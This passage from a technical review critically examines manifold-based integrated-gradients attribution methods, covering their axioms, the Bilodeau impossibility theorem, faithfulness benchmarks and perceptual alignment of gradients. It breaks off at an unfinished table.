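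No attribution formula can avoid this trade-off. On the curve x₂ = x₁², the models F = x₂ and F = x₁² have the same outputs, so any method that uses only those outputs must give them the same attributions. But completeness and the dummy axiom together require attributions to x₁ and x₂ of 0 and 1 for F = x₂, and 1 and 0 for F = x₁². So no method can satisfy completeness, the dummy axiom and independence from off-data behaviour all at once. Unprojected path attribution depends on off-data behaviour, and the projected version violates the dummy axiom.

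The projection also depends on the units of the features, because the units determine which directions are perpendicular. If we rescale the lesion so that it runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the split between the marker and the lesion changes from 1/2 and 1/2 to about 0.01 and 0.99. The choice of units matters less for pixels than for a table of incomes and ages.

A projection is also limited by how accurately the tangent is estimated. A VAE's generator provides an estimate, but the VAE that Zaher and colleagues trained has one latent number for every 12 pixel values. If a gradient points in a random direction, projecting it onto a surface with that many dimensions leaves 29% of its length, while projecting it onto a manifold of 300 dimensions would leave 5%. Much of the unconstrained gradient could therefore remain after the projection.

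In *Riemannian Integrated Gradients*, Costanza and Simpson (2025) attribute the output to directions along the manifold at the input rather than to pixels. They carry each direction along the geodesic without turning it relative to the manifold (parallel transport), and multiply the slope of F in that direction by the path's speed in it. The attributions of a full set of perpendicular directions sum to the change in output. The method uses only the model's behaviour on the manifold, so λ has no effect. But a curve has only one direction along it, which receives the whole attribution of 1, so the method does not determine how x₁ and x₂ share it.

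On a manifold with more dimensions, the result depends heavily on the choice of directions. If one of them is the geodesic's direction, it gets the whole change in output and the others get zero. Costanza and Simpson suggest using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the attributions. Since a geodesic's direction stays constant under parallel transport, at most two of that matrix's eigenvalues can be nonzero, and these two can't have the same sign. The explanation of a photograph would then consist of at most two patterns, one that raises the output and one that lowers it. Costanza and Simpson have not yet tested the method on data.

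### Unchanged features and symmetry

The shape of the data also determines how much credit an unchanged feature gets when a curved path moves it away from its value and back. Take F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1), and suppose the data force the path to follow

x₁ = t, x₂ = 1 − 2t(1 − t)

The value of x₂ falls from 1 to 1/2 and then returns to 1. The attributions are

A₁ = ∫₀¹ (1 − 2t + 2t²) dt = 2/3

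A₂ = ∫₀¹ t(4t − 2) dt = 1/3

The straight line attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The curve attributes 1/3 to x₂ because x₂ falls while x₁ is small and rises while x₁ is large. The fall contributes −1/12 and the rise 5/12. If x₂ fell to 0 along a curve of the same form, its attribution would be 2/3.

An attribution of 1/3 to x₂ is hard to defend if the question is why the output differs between this baseline and this input, because x₂ has the same value in both. With black fur and a black baseline, the user may want the fur to receive credit, but the amount still depends on how much those pixels brighten and darken along the path. Niwarthana and colleagues prevent unchanged features from receiving credit by using only genotypes that match both endpoints wherever the endpoints match each other.

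Symmetry can also fail, as it does for the product x₁x₂ on the curve x₂ = x₁², and tangent projection barely changes this. Niwarthana and colleagues accept the loss of symmetry in their method and argue that the difference in attributions reflects how the features vary together in real people. This is reasonable if the explanation is meant to be partly about the data, but if it is meant to be only about the model, the curve has introduced a difference that the model doesn't contain.

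Costanza and Simpson state that all path methods satisfy symmetry, which seems to contradict this example. They prove this by swapping the two features in the path as well as in the model. This turns the curve x₂ = x₁² into x₁ = x₂² and swaps the attributions to 2/3 and 1/3. But a method that uses x₂ = x₁² for this input still treats the two features unequally. For curved manifolds, they replace symmetry with isometry invariance, which requires that any transformation preserving all distances on the manifold also preserves the attributions. Swapping x₁ and x₂ moves most points off the curve, so isometry invariance does not apply to this swap.

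### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study whether attributions reveal how a model responds when one feature changes near the input. A user might ask whether the output rises or falls as income increases, or whether it depends on a watermark at all. The user chooses between two such hypotheses by looking only at the attributions. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method,

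specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. Random guessing achieves a sum of exactly 1, and attributions can't guarantee a higher sum.

Besides completeness, the theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, at least for the feature in question, as a black image does for a bright pixel. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks does. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the IG axioms. It requires only that in an additive model, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model.

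The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Take a single feature with baseline 0 and input 1. The model f(x) = x − 1 rises everywhere, and its attribution is f(1) − f(0) = 1. Another model rises from −1 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls through 0 at x = 1. Its attribution is also 1. Since the attribution depends only on the model's outputs at the two endpoints, it can't show whether the output rises or falls near the input.

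Bilodeau and colleagues name only IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, as examples, but their theorem also covers paths on the manifold that start exactly at the baseline and end exactly at the input. Attributions along such paths satisfy completeness, and in an additive model every path gives the same attributions, so these methods meet the theorem's linearity condition. This holds even when the path depends on the model, as in Guided IG. Manifold IG's endpoints are reconstructions, which breaks strict completeness, but the same kind of example works if the reconstructed input lies within the neighbourhood in question and the reconstructed baseline lies outside it.

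Tangent projection does not satisfy the theorem's linearity condition, because it can assign a nonzero attribution to a feature whose term in an additive model is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't make it any more useful for answering these questions. In the X-ray example, it gives the same attributions whether or not the network responds to the marker.

IG and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem is about what users can't infer from them as a result. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's description of the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

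The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and its counterexamples need not be networks that training would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing a feature raised the output and if the output was sensitive to that feature. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler local methods, such as the plain gradient, did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

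IG was also not designed to answer these questions. An attribution can correctly divide the change in output from the baseline without predicting the effect of a small change to the input. A manifold path may still improve that division if the network is well behaved near the data. For a specific question, such as whether a network uses a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model. For a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of more than 1% at least 90% of the time. Many of those runs would use images off the data manifold.

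## What faithfulness measurements show

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained image classifier, so researchers test an attribution map by changing the input and checking whether the output responds as the attributions suggest. The published tests of Manifold IG and competing methods use infidelity, insertion and deletion scores, and magnitude-aligned scoring. A map can score well on any of these for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

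### What each test rewards

Infidelity treats the attributions as forecasts. The tester subtracts a random perturbation ξ from the input and compares the actual change in output with the change the attributions predict:

Infidelity = E[(Σᵢ ξᵢAᵢ − (F(x) − F(x − ξ)))²]

Lower infidelity is better. The formula multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, which treats the attribution as a slope. Path attributions are slopes multiplied by distances, so the formula can penalise a correct answer. Take the linear model F = 2x₁ − x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 3). IG gives 6 and −3, which are exactly the values of the model's two terms. If the perturbations are independent with standard deviation σ, these attributions have an infidelity of 20σ², while a map of all zeros has an infidelity of 5σ². Dividing each attribution by the distance its feature travelled would reduce IG's infidelity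 to 0.

Insertion and deletion scores avoid this problem because they use only the order of the pixels. If the tester ranks pixels by absolute value, as Martino and Tschiatschek do, the scores also ignore sign, so a pixel that strongly lowers the model's output is inserted or deleted as early as one that strongly raises it. Picard and colleagues found that the choice of replacement for missing pixels can also change how the methods rank.

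Magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS) modifies the insertion and deletion tests to account for the sizes of the attributions. After each insertion step, it compares the share of the model's confidence that has returned with the share of the total absolute attribution that the restored pixels hold. The step's score is the first share minus the gap between the two, or zero if that is negative. If the restored pixels have brought back 60% of the confidence and hold 50% of the attribution, the step scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If they hold 90% of the attribution instead, it scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The deletion version adds the gap because lower scores are better in that test. The final score in both versions is the area under the curve of the step scores.

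MAS is based on the assumption that confidence grows in proportion to attribution, which fails when features work together. For the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), replacing either feature with 0 makes the output 0. IG splits the attribution evenly, so half of it remains after the first removal, and its MAS deletion score is 0.5. A map that gives all the attribution to one feature scores 0.25, where lower is better, and the two maps tie on insertion. A map can therefore get a better MAS result by crediting only one of two interchangeable features.

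### The original result for Manifold IG

Zaher and colleagues measured infidelity for four methods on their pet and flower images:

| Method | Infidelity, pets | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 7.65 | 15.26 |
| Blur IG | 6.41 | 12.19 |
| Smooth IG | 4.30 | 9.81 |
| Manifold IG | 1.86 | 3.46 |

Manifold IG's infidelity is about a quarter of IG's on both datasets. This is the main numerical evidence that Manifold IG's path gives more faithful attributions. The figures have no error bars, and it is not stated how many images were used or which of the three classifiers produced the results.

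The scale of the infidelity scores is also odd. Zaher and colleagues suggest perturbing the input by its difference from a noisy baseline, which turns the photograph almost entirely black or white. They call infidelity a robust variant of completeness, and the two are closely related for this kind of perturbation. Without the noise, IG's average gradients would predict the change in output exactly, so their infidelity would be 0. The attributions would not predict it exactly, because they already include the distance from the baseline and the infidelity formula multiplies by it again. In the linear example, returning to the baseline lowers the output by 3, but the attributions 6 and −3 give a predicted fall of 3 · 6 − 3 · 3 = 9.

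If F was a probability in these tests, it could not change by more than 1, so a blank map would have an infidelity of at most 1, which is lower than that of every method in the table, including Manifold IG. If F was a logit, it could change by more than 1, and a blank map might do better or worse than these methods. In both cases, a method can lower its infidelity by producing smaller attributions.

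Even if the figures are accurate, the improvement could come from the curve of the path or just from using the VAE. The classifiers were trained on the VAE's reconstructions, which favours any path made of decoded images. A comparison with Enhanced IG, which decodes a straight latent path, would help separate the two explanations, but Zaher and colleagues compared the methods only by eye.

### A benchmark on ordinary classifiers

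Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods, including Manifold IG. They used 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks with standard pretrained weights, so the classifiers had not been trained on reconstructions. The insertion and deletion tests replaced pixels with those from a blurred copy of the photograph. Confidence was scaled so that the fully blurred copy scored 0 and the original scored 1.

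| Method | Insertion, ResNet-18 | Deletion, ResNet-18 | Insertion, ResNet-152 | Deletion, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold IG | 0.405 | 0.197 | 0.609 | 0.333 |
| IG | 0.415 | 0.178 | 0.587 | 0.324 |
| Guided IG | 0.448 | 0.147 | 0.631 | 0.275 |
| Geodesic IG | 0.430 | 0.135 | 0.651 | 0.229 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.477 | 0.122 | 0.682 | 0.215 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.130 | 0.681 | 0.265 |
| Blur IG | 0.563 | 0.096 | 0.704 | 0.206 |

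Manifold IG did about as well as straight-line IG. Its insertion score was higher than IG's on three networks and lower on three, never by more than 0.022. Its deletion score was worse on all six, by 0.009 to 0.020, though the 95% intervals overlap on every network except VGG-19. The MAS results were close too. On MAS insertion, for example, Manifold IG scored 0.440 to IG's 0.443 on ResNet-18, and 0.608 to IG's 0.588 on ResNet-152.

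Guided IG and Geodesic IG, whose paths depend on the classifier, beat both IG and Manifold IG in insertion and deletion tests on every network. SmoothGrad did better still, although it averages gradients around the photograph rather than along a path. That result is hard to reconcile with the tests by Myana and colleagues, in which SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score of six methods on every network, so a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another.

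Blur IG beat FRInGe and the other nine methods in the insertion and deletion tests on all six networks. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that it may benefit because its path and the tests both blur the photograph. They haven't checked this by replacing the missing pixels with something other than blur. FRInGe had the highest MAS insertion score on five networks, and Blur IG had the highest on VGG-19.

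None of these scores requires the attributions to add up to the correct total. In a smaller trial on 64 photographs with Inception-v3, the faster variant FRInGe-B missed that total by 48% on average but still had the best insertion score, 0.715. IG with 300 steps missed it by 1% and scored 0.652. IG scored almost the same with 100 steps (0.651) and 200 steps (0.653), so numerical error wasn't limiting its score.

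The benchmark is weak evidence against Zaher and colleagues' method because it tested a reduced version. The path had only 12 points and was refined at most three times instead of up to 300, so it probably stayed close to a straight latent path. The benchmark also averaged gradients of the probability, instead of multiplying the logit's gradient by the pixel change in each segment and summing the results. The path's endpoints were reconstructions, while the test measured the classifier's confidence on the original photograph.

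Martino and Tschiatschek also had an interest in the outcome. They tuned FRInGe separately for each network on a subset of the test photographs, using a combination of insertion, deletion and infidelity. This tuning makes FRInGe's lead harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain why a rival such as Guided IG scored better than Manifold IG.

### Infidelity and the blank map

Manifold IG did have lower infidelity than IG on all six networks. The perturbations here were small random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the values aren't comparable with those of Zaher and colleagues.

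| Network | IG | Manifold IG | SmoothGrad | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.189 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.121 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.192 | 0.116 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| VGG-19 | 0.419 | 0.356 | 0.342 | 0.343 |

The last three columns are almost identical, although the methods behind them have little in common and differ widely on insertion. One explanation is that these are roughly the scores of a blank map. If every attribution is close to zero, the predicted change is close to zero as well, and the formula reduces to

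E[(F(x) − F(x − ξ))²]

This is the network's typical squared response to the noise, and it doesn't depend on the explanation. Martino and Tschiatschek don't report the score of a blank map, so this is an inference. They could test it by scoring one.

Geodesic IG's infidelity supports this reading. It ranged from 3,810 to 6,290, tens of thousands of times higher than IG's on most networks, although Geodesic IG had better insertion and deletion scores. When the perturbation is random noise with variance σ², an oversized attribution map adds about σ² times the sum of its squared attributions to the infidelity. On ResNet-18, this implies that Geodesic IG's attributions were nearly 300 times as large as IG's. Dividing them all by 1,000 would reduce the infidelity from 3,810 to about 0.06 without changing their relative sizes.

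The tested version of Manifold IG should also produce small attributions, because it uses gradients of the probability while the test measures changes in the logit. Ignoring the other categories, a probability changes at most a quarter as fast as its logit, since its derivative with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). Manifold IG's lower infidelity may therefore be due to the choice of output rather than the path. A fairer test would have every method explain the same output and would rescale each map to best fit the observed changes.

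### Geometry or smoothing

Manifold IG, Geodesic IG and FRInGe all assume that a suitable metric leads to a better path. Martino and Tschiatschek tested this for FRInGe by removing parts of it. Their Euclidean version uses the same target sequence of predictions as FRInGe, but changes the image directly along the gradient of the mismatch, with no Fisher–Rao metric and no smoothing. Another version has the metric but no smoothing, and a third smooths the image but not the individual steps.

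| Version | MAS insertion, ResNet-18 | MAS insertion, ResNet-152 | MAS insertion, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, no smoothing | 0.414 | 0.591 | 0.688 |
| Fisher–Rao metric, no smoothing | 0.399 | 0.581 | 0.681 |
| Fisher–Rao metric, image smoothing only | 0.461 | 0.624 | 0.676 |
| Full FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.691 | 0.761 |

Without smoothing, the metric did slightly worse than plain Euclidean tracking on insertion, deletion and both MAS scores for all six networks, although most of the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. It also did worse than ordinary IG on insertion and deletion for every network. Adding both smoothing terms raised its MAS insertion score on ResNet-18 from 0.399 to 0.597. Infidelity on that network was 0.058 for all four versions, which again suggests that infidelity was measuring something other than the quality of the maps.

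The metric may still help once the path is smooth, but the benchmark doesn't test this because it has no Euclidean version with both smoothing terms. In the single example of Euclidean tracking with image smoothing, the map was still speckled. Martino and Tschiatschek also tuned the Euclidean, unsmoothed and full versions separately, so other settings differ between them. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry.

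Smoothing could raise these scores without making the explanation more faithful. A smooth map gives neighbouring pixels similar ranks, so the insertion test restores whole patches of the photograph. A classifier can probably recognise a sharp patch on a blurred background more easily than the same number of scattered pixels. VAE-based paths might benefit in the same way, because each latent variable changes many neighbouring pixels together. Blurring IG's finished map and repeating the tests would show how much smoothness alone raises the scores.

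### Results for Manifold-Aligned Guided IG

Kim and colleagues report that Manifold-Aligned Guided IG outperformed earlier path methods on ImageNet, pet and flower images with several classifiers. Their summary for general readers is a little more cautious, claiming an advantage over most existing path methods. The method works with ordinary classifiers and published VAEs, so these results are more relevant to deployed systems than the original Manifold IG experiment. But the comparison ran Manifold IG for only two geodesic iterations, so it mainly shows that guiding a latent path by the classifier's gradients works better than leaving it nearly straight.

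Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to gathering gradients from images close to the photograph. SmoothGrad's good scores in the FRInGe benchmark are consistent with this explanation. But Miglani and colleagues found that on the straight-line path, gradients from the last part, nearest the photograph, were less faithful to the model than those from earlier in the path. Both findings may be right, because the decoded images differ from faded photographs and the tests also differ.

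### Tests with opposite biases

If every perturbation test is biased, researchers can at least use several with different biases. Kim and colleagues do this for Spectral IG, and also run tests that retrain the network or compare attribution maps with the object's location. In their genotype study, Niwarthana and colleagues use two perturbation tests with opposite biases, along with simulated data for which they know the correct answer.

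The cohort-path method follows the data without a generative model. It links each person in the training set to the five people with the most similar genotypes, then finds the shortest chain of links from a healthy person, who serves as the baseline, to the person whose prediction it explains. It integrates gradients along this chain and averages the attributions over several healthy baselines.

The first test resets the top-ranked variants one by one to a reference value and leaves the others unchanged. This can create genotypes that nobody has, and it favours methods that score each variant separately. The second test replaces each altered genotype with the nearest one in the cohort, which favours the cohort path. Niwarthana and colleagues treat the first as their main test because it is biased against their method.

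| Method | Deletion, one by one | Insertion, one by one | Deletion, real genotypes | Insertion, real genotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Changing one variant at a time | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| KernelSHAP with real genotypes | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Cohort path | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

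The cohort path beat IG on both tests, and the deletion difference was statistically significant even on the unfavourable one. This is stronger evidence for following the data than the image benchmarks provide. However, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values and here fills in missing variants from real genotypes, did equally well on the first test. Changing one variant at a time came close, although its attributions missed the required total by 29%. So the data help, but there may be good ways to use them other than a path.

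The second test has another weakness. Replacing an altered genotype with a real one may change many variants that the attribution method did not rank highly, because even nearest neighbours in the cohort differ at 198 variants on average.

Niwarthana and colleagues also removed parts of their method, but only on the second test. Removing the requirement to pass through real genotypes worsened the deletion score from 0.35 to 0.42. IG scored 0.47, so a little over half of the improvement over IG came from that requirement. Using a single path instead of averaging over paths worsened the score only to 0.37.

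### Do the paths pass through other people?

The method requires everyone in the chain to have every value that the two endpoints share, which casts doubt on this explanation. On average, the endpoints differ at 612 of the 1,654 variants, so an intermediate person must match them at the other 1,042.

Such people should be extremely rare. If the 198 differences between nearest neighbours fell at random, the chance that all of them were among the 612 permitted variants would be less than 1 in 10⁸⁰. Correlations between variants raise that chance, but probably not enough to matter in a study of 217 people.

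When no chain exists, the method falls back to a straight line between the endpoints. Niwarthana and colleagues acknowledge that the average distances don't prove longer chains exist, but they don't report how often the fallback occurs. They give an average chain length of 4.1 links, which is hard to reconcile with the rule unless that figure describes the network of people before the rule applies. If most paths were straight, something else would have to explain the improvement over IG, such as the choice and averaging of baselines.

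### Planted effects and failure conditions

For the simulation, Niwarthana and colleagues built artificial people from real human chromosome data, so that variants kept their natural correlations. They then chose 30 variants to cause a simulated disease, with effects that interacted in one version and added up in the other. They trained the same kind of network to predict the disease from 200, 500 or 2,000 people. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the causal variants are near the top of the ranking. The chance level is 0.018.

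| Method | Interacting effects, 200 people | Interacting, 500 | Interacting, 2,000 | Additive effects, 500 | Additive, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Changing one variant at a time | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| KernelSHAP with real genotypes | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Cohort path | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

One of the two conditions they set in advance for distrusting their results was the cohort path having an advantage over IG when effects are additive. Every path gives the same attributions for an additive model, so a clear advantage there would suggest a fault in the evaluation. The two methods scored almost equally, although a network trained on additive data may not learn a perfectly additive function. With interacting effects and 2,000 people, the cohort path scored 0.57 and IG 0.31. If a variant that is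 nearly inseparable from a causal one also counts as correct, the scores rise to 0.71 and 0.49.

The second condition was poor recovery with 200 people, roughly the size of the real cohort, where the cohort path reached only 0.19. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore treat their rankings of individual variants in the real data as weak evidence. Their real training set was even smaller, at 70% of the 217 people, and their test set was a tenth of the cohort, or only about 22 people.

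A method can recover planted causes without explaining the network faithfully. A network may rely on a harmless variant that is correlated with a causal one, and a faithful explanation should then credit the harmless variant. A method that uses the structure of the data could score better by finding the true cause, even though the network doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction between being true to the data and being true to the model. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that the cohort path finds causes than that it describes the classifier.

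The cohort path also gave more consistent attributions than IG. Across networks trained from different random seeds, the average rank correlation was 0.83 for the cohort path and 0.52 for IG. When the healthy baseline changed, the variance in the ranks of the top 100 variants was 14,800 for the cohort path and 68,400 for IG. These variances correspond to standard deviations of about 120 and 260 places, out of 1,654. Even 120 places is too much variation to support strong claims about a single variant.

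In the real data, the catalogue of genetic associations with Parkinson's disease already included six of the cohort path's top 100 variants and three of IG's, compared with 1.7 expected by chance. Niwarthana and colleagues do not count this as validation. Their network was trained on the same population that some of the known associations came from, and the studies behind the catalogue test variants one at a time, so they can miss the interactions that the cohort path is supposed to reveal.

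## Clearer pictures and perceptual alignment

Perceptual alignment is how well an attribution map matches what people find meaningful in an image. A well-aligned map of a dog photograph highlights the dog, or parts such as its nose and ears, in connected areas with little speckle. Faithfulness depends on what the network computes, so a map can have either quality without the other.

Suppose a network identifies the camera that took a photograph from flaws in its sensor, which make certain pixels slightly too bright or too dark. These pixels are spread across the frame, so the correct attribution map is a scatter of positive and negative dots. If the photograph shows a dog, a map with a crisp outline of the dog would look much better, but it would be wrong, because the network ignores the dog.

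### The pictures offered for Manifold IG

Zaher and colleagues claim that Manifold IG produces clearer, better-aligned maps than earlier methods. Their evidence is a set of example maps, including a grid that compares seven methods on several images. They judge these maps by eye, report no study with human raters, and don't explain how they selected the images. The examples show that Manifold IG can produce a cleaner map, but not how often it does.

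They also argue that Manifold IG should give cleaner maps, because gradients that lie along the data manifold tend to look meaningful and geodesics enforce this alignment. Manifold IG would then add up "perceptually aligned gradients". Two earlier studies support the claim that such gradients tend to look meaningful. But it doesn't follow that geodesics enforce the alignment, because a geodesic keeps the path on the manifold but not the gradients.

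### Attributions that lie along the manifold

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat an attribution map as a vector A with one entry per pixel value. They measure its alignment with the manifold by the fraction

φ = ‖PA‖ / ‖A‖

where P projects onto the tangent at the photograph. If φ is 1, adding a small multiple of the map to the photograph gives another realistic image. If φ is 0, the change leaves the manifold and looks like static. A random vector has a φ of about √(k/d), for a manifold of k dimensions among d pixel values.

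To know the tangent, they used autoencoders to generate or reconstruct images, then trained classifiers on the results. The images in their smaller set of handwritten digits have 1,024 pixels each and lie exactly on a 10-dimensional surface, so a random map has a φ of about 0.1. On this set, the classifier's plain gradient averaged 0.31 and gradient times input averaged 0.40. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input all averaged higher than the plain gradient on all six datasets, although the best method varied. None of the methods used a curved path.

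When they split the digit maps into a part along the tangent and a part perpendicular to it, the first looked structured and the second consisted of unrelated spots. They then asked 30 students, most with no experience of machine learning, to compare pairs of images:

| Pair and question | Average φ | Chose lower φ | Chose higher φ | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or gradient times input: which highlights the object better? | 0.27 and 0.43 | 36 | 217 | 47 |
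| Perpendicular or tangent part: which is more structured? | 0 and 1 | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| Two maps of the same digit: which is more structured? | 0.32 and 0.38 | 143 | 315 | 142 |

The students clearly preferred the better-aligned images. However, gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the photograph, so it can show the object's shape even when the gradient doesn't. The 300 answers about objects came from a pool of only 15 cases. For the other two questions, the instructions used random dots as an example of an unstructured image and a letter as an example of a structured one. The students knew nothing about the classifiers, so their answers measure perceptual alignment and can't show whether a map is faithful.

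Bordt and colleagues sometimes treat perceptual alignment and faithfulness as the same. In their examples of retinal photographs, they write that some maps "wrongly focus on the pupil". The pupil may be medically irrelevant, but a classifier with 92% accuracy could still be using it.

They also used the remove-and-retrain benchmark, which deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest, trains a new network on the damaged images, and measures the loss of accuracy. On the digits, a ranking computed from the tangent alone, with no knowledge of the classifier, did better than every attribution method tested. A method that uses a generative model could therefore do well on this benchmark simply because the model captures where digits vary. Bordt and colleagues note that the tangent would be a poor guide if the images also contained irrelevant objects.

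### Training on the manifold does not align the gradients

The digit experiment also tests an assumption behind Manifold IG. Like Zaher and colleagues' classifiers, Bordt and colleagues' digit classifier was trained only on images from a generator's surface, yet its gradients had an average φ of 0.31. The squared lengths of a gradient's parts along and perpendicular to the surface add up to its total squared length, so about 90% of the squared length of a typical gradient was perpendicular to the surface. Alignment rose early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

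Keeping the path on the surface doesn't remove this perpendicular part. In the earlier example with data on the curve x₂ = x₁², subtracting x₂ − x₁² from the model x₁x₂ changed the attributions from 1/3 and 2/3 to 4/3 and −1/3. The tangent at the input (1, 1) has direction (1, 2), so φ falls from 1 to 0.22 even though the path is the same.

Bordt and colleagues prove that even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment. In their construction, the data lie on a closed loop of straight segments. Half the loop runs parallel to the x₁ axis and half runs perpendicular to it, and the label is the sign of x₁. The classifier that separates the two labels by the widest margin uses only x₁, so its gradient points along that axis everywhere and is perpendicular to the loop on about half the data.

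This construction also casts doubt on their view that an attribution must lie along the tangent to count as an explanation. The classifier uses only x₁, so a map that credits only x₁ is correct, even where φ is 0. They argue that an attribution with no meaningful relation to the data isn't an explanation, even if it matters greatly to the model, but someone looking for a fault in the model may need such an attribution. Projecting the finished map onto the tangent would raise φ to 1, but, like projecting gradients onto the tangent, it can credit features that the model ignores.

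### Why robust classifiers have clearer gradients

Training a classifier to resist small changes in its input often makes its gradients look more like the objects in the images. On the digits, this training raised the average φ from 0.31 to 0.68. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes the resemblance to off-manifold robustness, which means that the output responds less to changes that leave the manifold than to changes along it.

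For small changes, off-manifold robustness and alignment are the same property. A change u shifts the output by about ∇F · u. If u is random noise with variance σ² in each pixel, the average squared shift is σ²‖∇F‖². If the noise keeps only its part perpendicular to the manifold, the average squared shift is σ²‖N‖², where N is the perpendicular part of the gradient. The ratio is

‖N‖² / ‖∇F‖² = 1 − φ²

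where φ now describes the gradient. For the ordinary digit classifier, this ratio is about 0.90, and for the robust one about 0.54. Even the robust classifier's gradients therefore have slightly more than half of their squared length off the manifold.

Robust training favours gradients along the manifold, even though it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of direction. Srinivas and colleagues consider a penalty on ‖∇F‖², which penalises both the part of the gradient along the manifold and N. The classifier needs the first part to tell one training image from another, so shrinking it makes the labels harder to fit, whereas shrinking N does not.

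They tested this on small colour photographs with several kinds of robust training. As the penalty on sensitivity grew, the networks first became less sensitive off the manifold, with little change along it. With a still larger penalty, they also became less sensitive along the manifold, and accuracy fell sharply. The gradients were most similar to the score of a diffusion model, by the perceptual measure LPIPS, at an intermediate penalty, where the networks were accurate and robust mainly off the manifold. No people rated the gradients in this test.

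The theory concerns a narrower manifold than the one Manifold IG uses. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. If cats and dogs appear equally often on every kind of carpet, the carpet is a distractor. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true distribution of each category, lie on the signal manifold and are zero on the distractor. They conclude that the signal manifold, rather than the full data manifold, accounts for gradients that look meaningful.

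A VAE has to reproduce the carpet as well as the dog, so a geodesic on its surface changes both and can place attribution on the carpet. The diffusion score that Srinivas and colleagues use for comparison has a similar problem, because it also describes the background. They therefore ran a separate test on digits with a letter "A" added as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and a robust network showed a much larger difference.

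Their explanation is based on how the classifier was trained. Robust training changes the gradients themselves, so a clearer map can accurately depict a changed classifier. Manifold IG changes the integration path instead, and these results don't show that this has the same effect.

### Choosing a baseline to get an aligned map

Alignment can also guide the choice of baseline. In *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025) choose the baseline so that the IG map lies along the tangent at the input, which they say makes explanations more user-friendly.

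With a free choice of baseline, however, the data can determine the map almost entirely. Take the input (1, 1), where the tangent again points in the direction (1, 2), and two linear models:

| Model | Attributions from (0, 0) | Aligned baseline | Attributions from the aligned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 4x₂ | 1 and 4 | (0, 1/2) | 1 and 2 |
| 4x₁ + x₂ | 4 and 1 | (3/4, −1) | 1 and 2 |

The first model depends mainly on x₂ and the second mainly on x₁, but the aligned maps are identical. Completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because both outputs rise from 2 to 5. The explanations use different baselines and each is correct for its own, but a reader who sees only the maps can't tell the models apart.

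Requiring the baseline to be a real data point limits this freedom, but exact alignment may then be impossible. For the product x₁x₂, the only point on the curve x₂ = x₁² that satisfies the condition is the input itself, and using it as the baseline makes every attribution zero.

### What the generator adds to the picture

A path attribution multiplies each derivative by a pixel change, and the pixel change alone can make the object appear in the map. For example, a model that returns the average brightness of its n pixel values has a derivative of 1/n for every pixel, so with a black baseline its attribution map is the photograph scaled down. The map is faithful and perfectly sharp, and it shows a dog whenever the photograph does, even though the model can't recognise one.

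This happens on every path, including the straight line. On a manifold path, the generator also decides when each pixel changes, and this can add structure that the straight line doesn't have. Suppose a path has ten steps and the classifier's derivatives are pure noise, independent from step to step, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The table gives the standard deviation of the attribution for three pixels:

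| Pixel and its movement on the manifold path | Manifold path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
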